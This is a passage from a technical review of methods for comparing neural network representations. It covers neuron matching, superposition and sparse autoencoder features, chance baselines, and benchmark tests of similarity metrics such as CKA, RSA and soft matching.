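- Every layer is minimal, which roughly means that it contains no redundant neurons.
- The weights avoid an exceptional set that has probability zero under a smooth random distribution. Training does not draw weights at random, so it could in principle favour this set. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect that but leave the question open.
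- For the approximate version, a small error in one layer must correspond to a limited error in the layer before it. Let $G$ be the product of the largest factors by which the error can grow at each step back from the final layer.

Yamins and Nayebi then prove that, if the error $e$ at the final layer is small enough, the share of neurons in an earlier layer that fail to match with accuracy $\theta$ is at most

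$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{G\,e}{1-\theta}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in that earlier layer. The guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. Suppose the layer has 512 neurons, we require an accuracy of 0.9, and the error can double at each step. To guarantee a match for half the neurons five layers back, the final error must be at most 0.05. Ten layers back, it must be at most 0.0016. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real architectures, so we don't know whether the bound says anything useful about trained networks.

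We don't know $m(\varepsilon)$ for real tasks either. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be a sizeable share of the layer, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, and suggest measuring it by pruning networks or narrowing their layers. If the task stays the same while the layer becomes 32 times wider, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment, $m(\varepsilon)$ should grow much less than $N$, shrinking the guaranteed share of matched neurons. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect very wide networks to match neuron for neuron.

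For transformers, the theory predicts privileged axes inside MLP blocks and matching attention heads, but no privileged axes in the residual stream. A 2025 study by Kapoor and others found no privileged axes in vision transformers, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that the study examined the wrong part of the network. The small but consistent effect in language models is a problem for this part of the theory, since something other than the nonlinearity must be producing it.

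### What a layer contains and how its neurons divide the work

Rotating a layer's neuron axes changes what each neuron responds to, but not what a linear readout can extract from the layer. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) calls the first encoding and the second decoding, and argues that researchers often draw conclusions about encoding from metrics that only measure decoding.

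To separate the two, they trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an additional training objective pulled together the tuning curves of neurons that preferred the same digit. These networks ended up with distinct groups of neurons that specialised in particular digits, while neurons in the ordinary networks varied more gradually. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both cases. The table compares each kind of network with ordinary ones, averaged over 20 seeds:

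| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three measures show no statistically significant difference, but the last, which compares distances between neurons within each network, clearly detects the grouping.

The networks also differed in accuracy on strongly blurred digits, with 32% for the ordinary networks and 28% for the others. This suggests that the organisation of neurons can matter even when the decoding metrics agree. But the additional objective could have changed the networks in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the grouping caused the lower accuracy.

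In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons could bring the decoding metrics close to their maximum. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5% was enough. A high score therefore does not necessarily show what most of the neurons do.

However, Gromov–Wasserstein similarity can't show whether two networks have the same neurons. The neurons in $\{a,b\}$ are 1.41 apart, and so are those in its 45° rotation, so the measure treats the two layers as identical. It would also treat $\{a,b\}$ as identical to a pair of uncorrelated neurons unrelated to $a$ or $b$. Soft matching distinguishes all three layers, placing $\{a,b\}$ at a distance of 0.77 from its rotation and 1.41 from the unrelated pair.

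## When the same features are spread over different neurons

If two layers differ only by a rotation, linear regression can predict each perfectly from the other. But two layers can also represent exactly the same features when no linear map converts one layer's activations into the other's. This can happen in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions in activation space overlap.

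Take two networks with two neurons each, and four features of which exactly one is active on each input:

| Active feature | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In both networks, each of the four inputs produces a different set of activations, so neither network has lost a feature. But features 1 and 2 share the first neuron in X, while features 1 and 3 share it in Y. One-to-one matching and semi-matching both give a score of only 0.5, and linear regression from either network explains half the variance in the other.

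A ReLU is enough to recover the features. In X, ReLU($x_1$) is active only for feature 1 and ReLU($-x_1$) only for feature 2. Treating every neuron this way recovers four features from each network, and the two sets match perfectly. This works only because the features are sparse. If features 1 and 2 were active together, they would cancel in X, and the input would look as if it had no active feature.

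### How mixing lowers the matching score

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, analyse this problem with a simple model. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column for each of $F$ features. Both networks mix the same features with different weights:

$$X=ZA_x,\qquad Y=ZA_y$$

Column $i$ of a mixing matrix $A$ contains the weights of the features in neuron $i$. Assume that the features are centred, uncorrelated and of unit length, so that $Z^{\top}Z=I$, and that the neurons' tuning curves have unit length too. The table of correlations between the two networks is then

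$$X^{\top}Y=A_x^{\top}Z^{\top}ZA_y=A_x^{\top}A_y$$

One-to-one matching solves the assignment problem for this table. $Z$ has dropped out, so the score depends only on how the networks mix the features. It is 1 only if both mixing matrices have the same columns in some order. (Longon and colleagues also allow sign flips, but a flipped neuron has a correlation of −1 with its counterpart, so this is correct only if we ignore the sign.)

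Suppose a neuron in X represents a single feature, and a neuron in Y mixes that feature equally with two others. The first neuron's column has a single 1, and the second neuron's column has three entries of $1/\sqrt3$. The inner product of the columns, and therefore the correlation between the neurons, is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58. For an equal mix of $n$ features it is $1/\sqrt n$. The earlier example with $(a\pm b)/\sqrt2$ is the case $n=2$. If we only count matches with a correlation of at least 0.5, a neuron that mixes five features equally can't match any single-feature neuron, because $1/\sqrt5$ is 0.45.

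If every neuron in X represents one feature and every neuron in Y mixes $n$ features equally, no correlation in the table exceeds $1/\sqrt n$, so the scores from one-to-one matching, semi-matching and soft matching can't exceed it either. The limit is higher if the mixture is unequal. For example, if one of three features contributes nine times as much variance as each of the others, the neuron's correlation with that feature is 0.90.

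### Conditions for recovering the features

Longon and colleagues prove that the matching score returns to 1 if we recover the features from each network and match those instead. The proof relies on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. It requires that:

- At most $K$ features are active on each input.
- Both mixing matrices satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that mixing roughly preserves the length of sparse feature vectors $z$:

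$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|A^{\top}z\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2,\qquad \delta<\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$$

- The recovery method finds the sparse solution exactly.

Longon and colleagues state the second condition for vectors with up to $K$ active features, but it has to hold for up to $2K$. Two inputs with $K$ active features each can differ in $2K$ features. If mixing mapped that difference to zero, the inputs would have identical activations.

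The correction matters for one of their own examples. One network groups its features as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, while the other groups them as (2,3), (4,5) and so on. With equal weights, the best-matched neurons share one feature out of two and have a correlation of 0.5. Longon and colleagues present this as a score that superposition has lowered. But the first network has the same activations for feature 1 as for feature 2, so nobody could recover which of them was active, whereas the second network distinguishes them. The networks really do carry different information. (The condition is also stricter than necessary. The four-feature example at the start violates it, because opposite features cancel, but recovery works there because only one feature is active at a time and its value is never negative.)

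A layer needs enough neurons to satisfy the condition. As Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, random mixing weights very probably satisfy it if the layer has at least some constant times $K\ln(F/K)$ neurons. For 1,000 features with eight active at a time, this expression is about 39. The exact constant is unknown, but the layer can have far fewer neurons than features.

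Compressed sensing also assumes that we know the mixing matrix. For a trained network, we have only the activations and have to learn the matrix and the features together, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Matching sparse autoencoder features

The usual tool for learning them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations $h$ from a larger set of mostly inactive features $z$:

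$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each SAE feature has an activation on every input and adds a direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. Some SAEs use ReLU as $\sigma$ and penalise large activations during training. Others, called TopK SAEs, set all but the $k$ largest activations to zero.

Longon and colleagues first tested the approach on artificial data with 64 known features. Each feature was zero 90% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress the features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct them. Even for features that both networks represented, the weights of almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best partner, because the two networks had mixed the same features differently.

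They then trained a TopK SAE on each network and applied soft matching to the SAE features. With 16 and 32 neurons, the score was much higher than for the neurons, and with 32 it approached 1. With eight neurons it was lower. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two smallest networks represented different features. This is plausible because an average input has 6.4 active features, which makes $K\ln(F/K)$ about 15. If they are right, the lower score is the more accurate one.

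Sparse activations in a larger space might match better for reasons unrelated to recovering features. To control for this, Longon and colleagues replaced one of the two trained SAEs with a randomly initialised one. Because the other SAE was trained, this control doesn't show how well two random SAEs would match.

A test on real networks compared an intermediate and a deep layer in two ResNet50s and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, with a different seed for each network in a pair. SAE features raised the soft matching score in both layers of the transformers and in the deep layer of the ResNets, but lowered it in the intermediate ResNet layer. One explanation is that deeper layers represent more complex and sparser features, which suit superposition better. Earlier layers may have little to disentangle, so the errors an SAE introduces outweigh the benefit. But nobody knows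 the true features of these networks, so a higher score could also mean that the SAEs constructed new features that happen to match.

SAE features can also improve linear regression, but they are needed only for the predicting network. In the four-feature example, the first neuron of Y is feature 1 minus feature 3, so regression on the features recovered from X predicts it perfectly. In Longon and colleagues' experiments, SAE features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than raw neurons did. Predicting SAE features from SAE features worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because the errors of two SAEs add up. The exception was the toy model with 32 neurons. SAE features also improved predictions of brain scans by 13.9% for a ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. This is weaker evidence than the matching results, because an SAE gives the regression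 many additional nonlinear predictors, which could help even if they aren't the true features.

### The effect on measures that pair no neurons

Liu and colleagues show that superposition affects CKA, RSA and linear regression as well. Under the model above, the inner product of the activations for two inputs with features $z$ and $z'$ is $z^{\top}Gz'$, where $G=AA^{\top}$ describes how much the features' directions overlap. With many inputs and uncorrelated features, linear CKA and RSA both approach

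$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G_xG_y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(G_x^2)\operatorname{Tr}(G_y^2)}}$$

The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of $A_x^{\top}A_y$, the same table that one-to-one matching uses.

To see how low the score can get, Liu and colleagues assume that both networks have independent random weights with mean 0. With variance 1, each of the $N^2$ entries of the table has an expected square of $F$, so the numerator is $N^2F$ on average. For normally distributed weights, the denominator is about $NF(N+F+1)$, which gives

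$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{N}{N+F+1}$$

For 100 neurons and 1,000 features, this is 0.09, even though both networks represent all 1,000 features. Neuron matching does no better, since the correlation between a neuron and its best partner among the 100 would average about 0.08. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed closely with the theory. Independent random weights are close to a worst case, though, because networks trained on the same task may learn related mixtures of features.

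The score can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order if we want to know how many features they share. Suppose every network represents 1,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Extending the calculation to partly shared features gives:

| Neurons in the two networks | Shared features | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 450 and 450 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 450 and 150 | 100% | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations. They also suggest that larger models may look more alike partly because they compress their features less.

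SAEs undid most of this effect on artificial data. When Liu and colleagues trained SAEs with access to the true features, linear regression on the recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly, provided there were enough neurons. SAEs trained only on activations did almost as well. But regression can recombine features freely, so these results don't show that SAE features match one-to-one.

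Their test on real networks used the vision models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, SAE features from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than raw neurons did. However, they trained the two SAEs jointly, with an objective that included reconstructing each network's activations from the other network's features. The comparison favours the SAE features because training had already fitted their nonlinear step to the network they were used to predict.

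### Different seeds, different features

Separately trained SAEs have a more basic problem, since two of them can learn different features from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's random seed. They matched features one-to-one twice, once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and once by that of their encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on the language model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

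Larger SAEs usually agree less. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured agreement at three sizes, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a very small SAE with five seeds. Including two results from Paulo and Belrose, and allowing for somewhat different criteria, the shares of matched features are:

| Model | Features in the SAE | Matched across seeds |
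|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

In comparisons between networks, a small SAE gives reproducible features but may fail to separate everything a network has in superposition, while a large one adds mismatches that come from the SAE rather than the networks.

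Whether features may share a partner makes little difference here, although it does for neurons. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same proportion of common features whether or not they allowed sharing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used best-partner matching and found that one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features (an overlap of 0.978).

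Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features contributed much less to reconstructing the activations and often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Although they rarely reappeared individually, their directions spanned similar subspaces in every SAE.

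An experiment with known features suggests how this can happen. It used 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with their own directions and 20 in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. The axes within the plane were ambiguous, much like neuron axes in a layer that allows rotations. SAEs, a remedy for arbitrary neuron axes, can therefore have the same problem on a smaller scale.

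Training methods can reduce the disagreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction and reports more similar features across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should always report this consistency, and that suitable design choices can make it high. But consistent features aren't necessarily better. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU SAE, against 9.8% in a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. However, the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

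### When one feature becomes several

Features can also split. One SAE may have a single feature for punctuation where another has separate features for commas and full stops. If these two features are equally common and rarely active together, the punctuation feature has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. For $n$ equal parts the correlation is about $1/\sqrt n$, the same formula as for mixed neurons.

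The choice of matching rule therefore matters again. One-to-one matching pairs punctuation with one part, so the other part must be matched with something else. Soft matching can divide punctuation's weight between both parts, but the score is still 0.71 because it averages their correlations with punctuation instead of adding the parts together. A few-to-one mapping adds them and predicts punctuation perfectly.

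In vision models, splitting seems to explain few of the mismatches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature's contribution from a layer, did the same for its one-to-one match in an SAE with another seed, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Li then tried replacing the match with a combination of up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all features in the second SAE. Each row of the table covers 2,560 pairs:

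| Model and layer | Single match | Up to eight features | Weighted sum of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

If splitting caused most of the failures, combining features should have produced matches for many more pairs. The results also limit what we can conclude from shared subspaces, because the second SAE's features may be active on the wrong inputs even if their directions can be combined into the missing direction.

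Similar directions aren't enough for single matches either. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose decoder and encoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 failed the test. Li shows that the relative squared difference between what two features add to the layer is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ that of their activations, and $r$ the ratio of their activation strengths. With identical directions and equal strengths but $\rho=0.8$, the difference is 0.4, well above Li's limit of 0.25. A threshold on this difference predicted the outcome of the test correctly for about 99% of pairs.

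Optimal transport is also used to match SAE features. Li cites work by Cao and others that matches features across the layers of a language model and checks each match by substituting one feature for the other. Such checks are useful because the transport plan alone can't show whether matched features have the same function.

### Whether a low neuron score is an error

Longon and colleagues argue that superposition hides the "true" alignment between networks, so they treat a low neuron score as an error. Liu and colleagues say that the standard measures measure something different and aren't flawed. The four-feature example supports the second view. Switching off the first neuron affects features 1 and 2 in X but features 1 and 3 in Y, so a finding about that neuron in one network doesn't carry over to the other, and the score of 0.5 reflects this correctly. It would be a mistake, though,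 to conclude from the score that the networks represent different features.

If separately trained SAEs give a high score that random SAEs don't reach, the networks very likely share features. A low score is ambiguous, because the networks may differ or the SAEs may have divided the same features differently. Training two SAEs on each network would help to distinguish these cases. If features match about as often between networks as between two SAEs on the same network, the mismatches give little reason to think that the networks differ. Both comparisons should use the features' activations, since directions in different networks aren't comparable.

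SAE features can't replace neurons in every comparison, however. If we rotate a layer's activations, an SAE can absorb the rotation into its weights and keep exactly the same features, so matching SAE features can't detect privileged axes. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that networks might converge on similar mixtures of features. Only comparing the neurons themselves can show whether they do.

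## Testing metrics against chance and known answers

To compare neurons directly, we have to search thousands of candidates for each neuron's best partner. A search that large finds apparent matches even in pure noise.

### How the search inflates scores

Suppose we compare a neuron with $N$ noise neurons that have nothing to do with it, using $M$ independent inputs. Each correlation is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt M$, so the chance that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-Mt^2/2}$ or less. The expected number of noise neurons above $t$ is then about $Ne^{-Mt^2/2}$, which falls to 1 at

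$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{M}}$$

This is a good estimate of the largest correlation. For a layer of 4,096 neurons it gives:

| Independent inputs | Best correlation by chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

(The formula is slightly too high. The actual averages in the first two rows are about 0.35 and 0.115.)

Using more inputs reduces chance correlations much more than using a smaller layer. With 1,000 inputs, doubling the layer to 8,192 neurons only raises the estimate from 0.129 to 0.134. One-to-one matching also gives little protection against chance matches, because a noise neuron's second-best partner is only about 7% worse than its best. Chance can raise the scores of few-to-one mappings even more. With 1,000 inputs, the best five of 4,096 noise neurons together explain about 6% of a target's variance, compared with a little over 1% for the best positively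 correlated neuron alone.

Inflation can be worse in real data because inputs are rarely independent. A thousand images with 3,025 positions each don't provide three million independent samples, since neighbouring positions look alike. Many neurons' activations are also far from normally distributed. In the extreme case, each of 4,096 noise neurons is active on just one of 1,000 inputs, chosen at random. Another neuron of the same kind then has a 98% chance of having a correlation of exactly 1 with at least one of them.

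One solution is to choose partners on some inputs and calculate the score on others, as de Varda and colleagues did. The expected score for noise is then zero. But with few inputs, noise leads to wrong partners, so this method can underestimate how well two layers match.

### Universal neurons and the rotation baseline

Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens to look for universal neurons in GPT-2, so chance correlations of this kind were negligible. Their baseline deals with a different problem. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the axes, and searched the mixed neurons for the best partner too. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two maxima over the four other models:

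$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation with an original neuron in model $m$ and $\bar r$ the correlation with a mixed one.

More data doesn't remove this baseline. Suppose both layers' activity lies in the same $D$ directions and spreads evenly over them. The mixed neurons are then random directions in this space, and the best one has a correlation of about $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$ with any given neuron. This is the earlier formula with $D$ in place of $M$. For 4,096 neurons and 100 directions it gives 0.41, however many tokens we use. An excess of 0.5 then requires a correlation of 0.91, so the criterion can be much stricter than it looks.

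By this criterion, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 Small, 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. (The paper's count for GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, gives 1.27%.) Averaging over models hides little variation, because a neuron's highest and lowest correlations across the four models differed on average by only 0.049, or by 0.105 for universal neurons.

The universal neurons also differed from the other neurons in ways that the criterion doesn't require, which is better evidence that they are a distinct group than the percentage alone. They tended to have large weights and to be inactive on most inputs but very active on a few, as one would expect of neurons that respond to a single feature. The values of other neurons before the nonlinearity were close to normally distributed.

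The percentage itself depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, with 5 million tokens. They applied the threshold to each pair of models separately and averaged the shares:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
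| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share grew by about a fifth between the first and last checkpoints at every threshold, but its size depended heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the share, and raising it to 0.6 more than halved the share. A statement such as "5% of neurons are universal" therefore means little without the threshold.

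More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons had only a minimal effect. Since those others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons, this result is surprising enough to need an independent check.

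The share also depends on which transformations are allowed before matching. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied one SAE to the activations of Pythia-70M models with different seeds and counted the features whose activations correlated above 0.5. The share was 0–8%, depending on the place in the network, but rose to 15–51% after a rotation aligned the two models.

### Calibrating a metric by shuffling inputs

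Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) provide a more general baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, so that its response to one image is compared with the other network's response to a different image. This removes any relationship between the networks but preserves each network's own activations, including their skew and the correlations between neurons.

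They repeat this 200 times and calculate the metric after each shuffle. Together with the real score, this gives 201 values. The threshold $\tau$ is the 191st smallest, so an unrelated pair of networks has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. For metrics with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.12, for example, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1.

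The chance level differs greatly between metrics. Gröger and colleagues show that for CKA it grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. For two unrelated layers of $d$ normally distributed, independent neurons and $n$ inputs, linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. For mutual nearest neighbours between inputs, which measures how many of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, they derive a chance level of $k/(n-1)$. With 1,024 inputs and $k=10$, these formulas and the one for semi-matching give:

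| Neurons per layer | Linear CKA | Shared nearest neighbours | Semi-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Real layers usually vary in fewer directions than they have neurons, which lowers CKA values. Even so, comparing raw CKA scores between narrow and wide networks is risky when there are few inputs. Semi-matching has a similar but smaller problem.

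The second source of inflation is the search over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. The chance level of this maximum rises with the number of layer pairs, with an upper bound that grows as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs in the same way for all layers and repeating the entire search after each shuffle. Calibrating each pair before taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem.

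They applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that different models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even between vision and language. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images and measured how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the ranking of the language models by ability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours.

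Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. A correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend, though much weaker, so the results don't rule out some convergence in geometry.

The metrics in these experiments don't pair neurons, but the method works for any score. For neuron matching, we would have to repeat the matching after each shuffle, which multiplies the computation by 200. Positions from the same image or text should stay together during shuffling, since they aren't independent. A significant result also doesn't mean the similarity is large. An average over thousands of neurons varies so little between shuffles that even a tiny similarity will be above the threshold.

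If two layers differ only by a rotation, they score far above the shuffled baseline, because they carry the same information, but no higher than the rotated baseline. A claim that two networks share neurons therefore requires a comparison with the rotated baseline as well as the shuffled one.

### Tests with a known answer

A metric can give scores well above chance and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers have tested metrics on comparisons where they believe they know the right answer.

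Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different seeds. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, and counted the result as correct if the two layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct more than 99% of the time, linear regression less than half the time, and measures based on CCA at most about 15% of the time. They didn't test any neuron-matching metric.

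The result is strong evidence against using CCA for this purpose, but passing the test is weaker evidence in favor of a metric. A metric can pass by measuring any property that changes with depth. For example, in a network where every layer has a different width, comparing the number of neurons would identify every layer correctly.

Thobani and colleagues ran a related test that included soft matching. For each layer of each network, they calculated the average dissimilarity $a$ to the same layer in other networks and $b$ to different layers. The silhouette score is

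$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 if corresponding layers are much more alike than other layers. Of the three methods, the one that inverts the softplus did best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching. Soft matching also gave some neighbouring layers lower similarity scores than layers further apart.

The silhouette score, however, puts strict metrics at a disadvantage. Suppose soft matching gives dissimilarities of 0.7 for corresponding layers and 0.9 for others, while regression gives 0.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, but the silhouette scores are 0.22 and 0.50. A metric whose similarities are low overall will tend to have a low silhouette score, even if it never confuses two layers. Thobani and colleagues attribute the poor result for soft matching to its low similarity between corresponding layers, which they consider a real failure. Knowing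 how often each method identifies the right layer would be useful, since that depends only on the order of the scores.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt wanted a metric to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes. They varied the random seed or deleted some of a layer's principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by variance), measured the effect on accuracy, and checked whether each metric gave larger distances where accuracy changed more. They tested CKA, CCA-based measures and Procrustes distance, but not neuron matching. No metric was best in every case, although Procrustes distance did well overall. CKA often failed to detect the deletion of many principal components.

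A small calculation shows why. Suppose a layer has 100 principal components, five with a variance of 10 and 95 with a variance of 1. Deleting the 95 smaller ones removes about two-thirds of the variance. Linear CKA squares the variances, so its value between the original and reduced layers is still

$$\sqrt{\frac{5\cdot10^2}{5\cdot10^2+95\cdot1^2}}\approx0.92$$

Procrustes similarity doesn't square the variances and falls to $\sqrt{50/145}$, or 0.59. One-to-one matching would also give 0.59 if every neuron lost the same share of its variance, because a neuron's correlation with any neuron in the reduced layer can't exceed the square root of the share it keeps. Neuron matching should therefore detect this kind of damage about as well as Procrustes does. But its score would also change if the layer were rotated, which doesn't affect what a linear readout can extract, so it would probably be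 less specific by this standard.

The broadest comparison is *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues that tests more than 20 similarity measures on image, text and graph networks. Some of its tests use the networks' outputs. For example, one calculates the rank correlation, across pairs of networks, between the similarity of their representations and the difference in their accuracy. Other tests train groups of networks differently, for instance with different shares of random labels. A measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups.

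*ReSi* includes versions of both one-to-one neuron matching and semi-matching. No measure was best across all the tests and types of data, so it is risky to choose a metric from a single benchmark. The tests also don't check whether a metric pairs the right neurons. Simulated layers with planted counterparts, like those of Kapoor and colleagues, come closer to testing this.

### Separating families of models

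Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well metrics distinguish different kinds of vision model. They divided 35 models trained on ImageNet into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For most models they compared only the penultimate layer. A good metric should rate two models from the same family as more similar than two from different families.

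Their main measure of separation is d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within and between families. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 0.1, $d'$ is 2. If the scores are also normally distributed, a pair from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families 92% of the time.

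The next table also shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which estimates this probability directly over all pairs, and the results of the same team's follow-up, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*:

| Metric | $d'$ | Silhouette | AUC | $d'$ in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | – | – | – | 3.91 |
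| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 | 2.09 |
| CCA, two variants | – | – | – | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Among the metrics that map one network onto another, $d'$ falls as the mapping becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear prediction. Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter mappings preserve differences between families that flexible ones remove. The evidence supports this conclusion well for linear prediction, but less clearly for soft matching and Procrustes, because their AUCs are almost identical.

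The winner, RSA, is also a problem for the argument that strictness is what matters, because it doesn't match neurons at all. The follow-up uses a version of RSA based on Pearson correlation, which isn't strictly rotation-invariant, but linear CKA is, and it does almost as well. If the ability to separate families came from comparing individual neurons, a metric that ignores neuron axes shouldn't beat soft matching.

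Linear CKA and Procrustes both ignore rotations, but the gap between them is 0.95. The gap between Procrustes and soft matching, which is sensitive to rotations, is 0.63. How a metric turns activations into a score therefore seems to matter at least as much here as whether it ignores rotations. The test gives some reason to prefer soft matching to linear regression, but none to prefer it to CKA.

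The follow-up also combined several metrics using similarity network fusion, which strengthens similarities that several metrics support. This raised $d'$ to 12.42. But transforming the scores can change $d'$ a lot, even if their order stays the same. If every pair within a family scores above 0.5 and every other pair scores below it, replacing the scores with 1 and 0 makes $d'$ infinite without adding any information. Since the fusion method strengthens links between close neighbours, some of the increase may come from a similar effect. Applying the same strengthening to each metric alone would show how much combining them contributes.

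### What the tests assume

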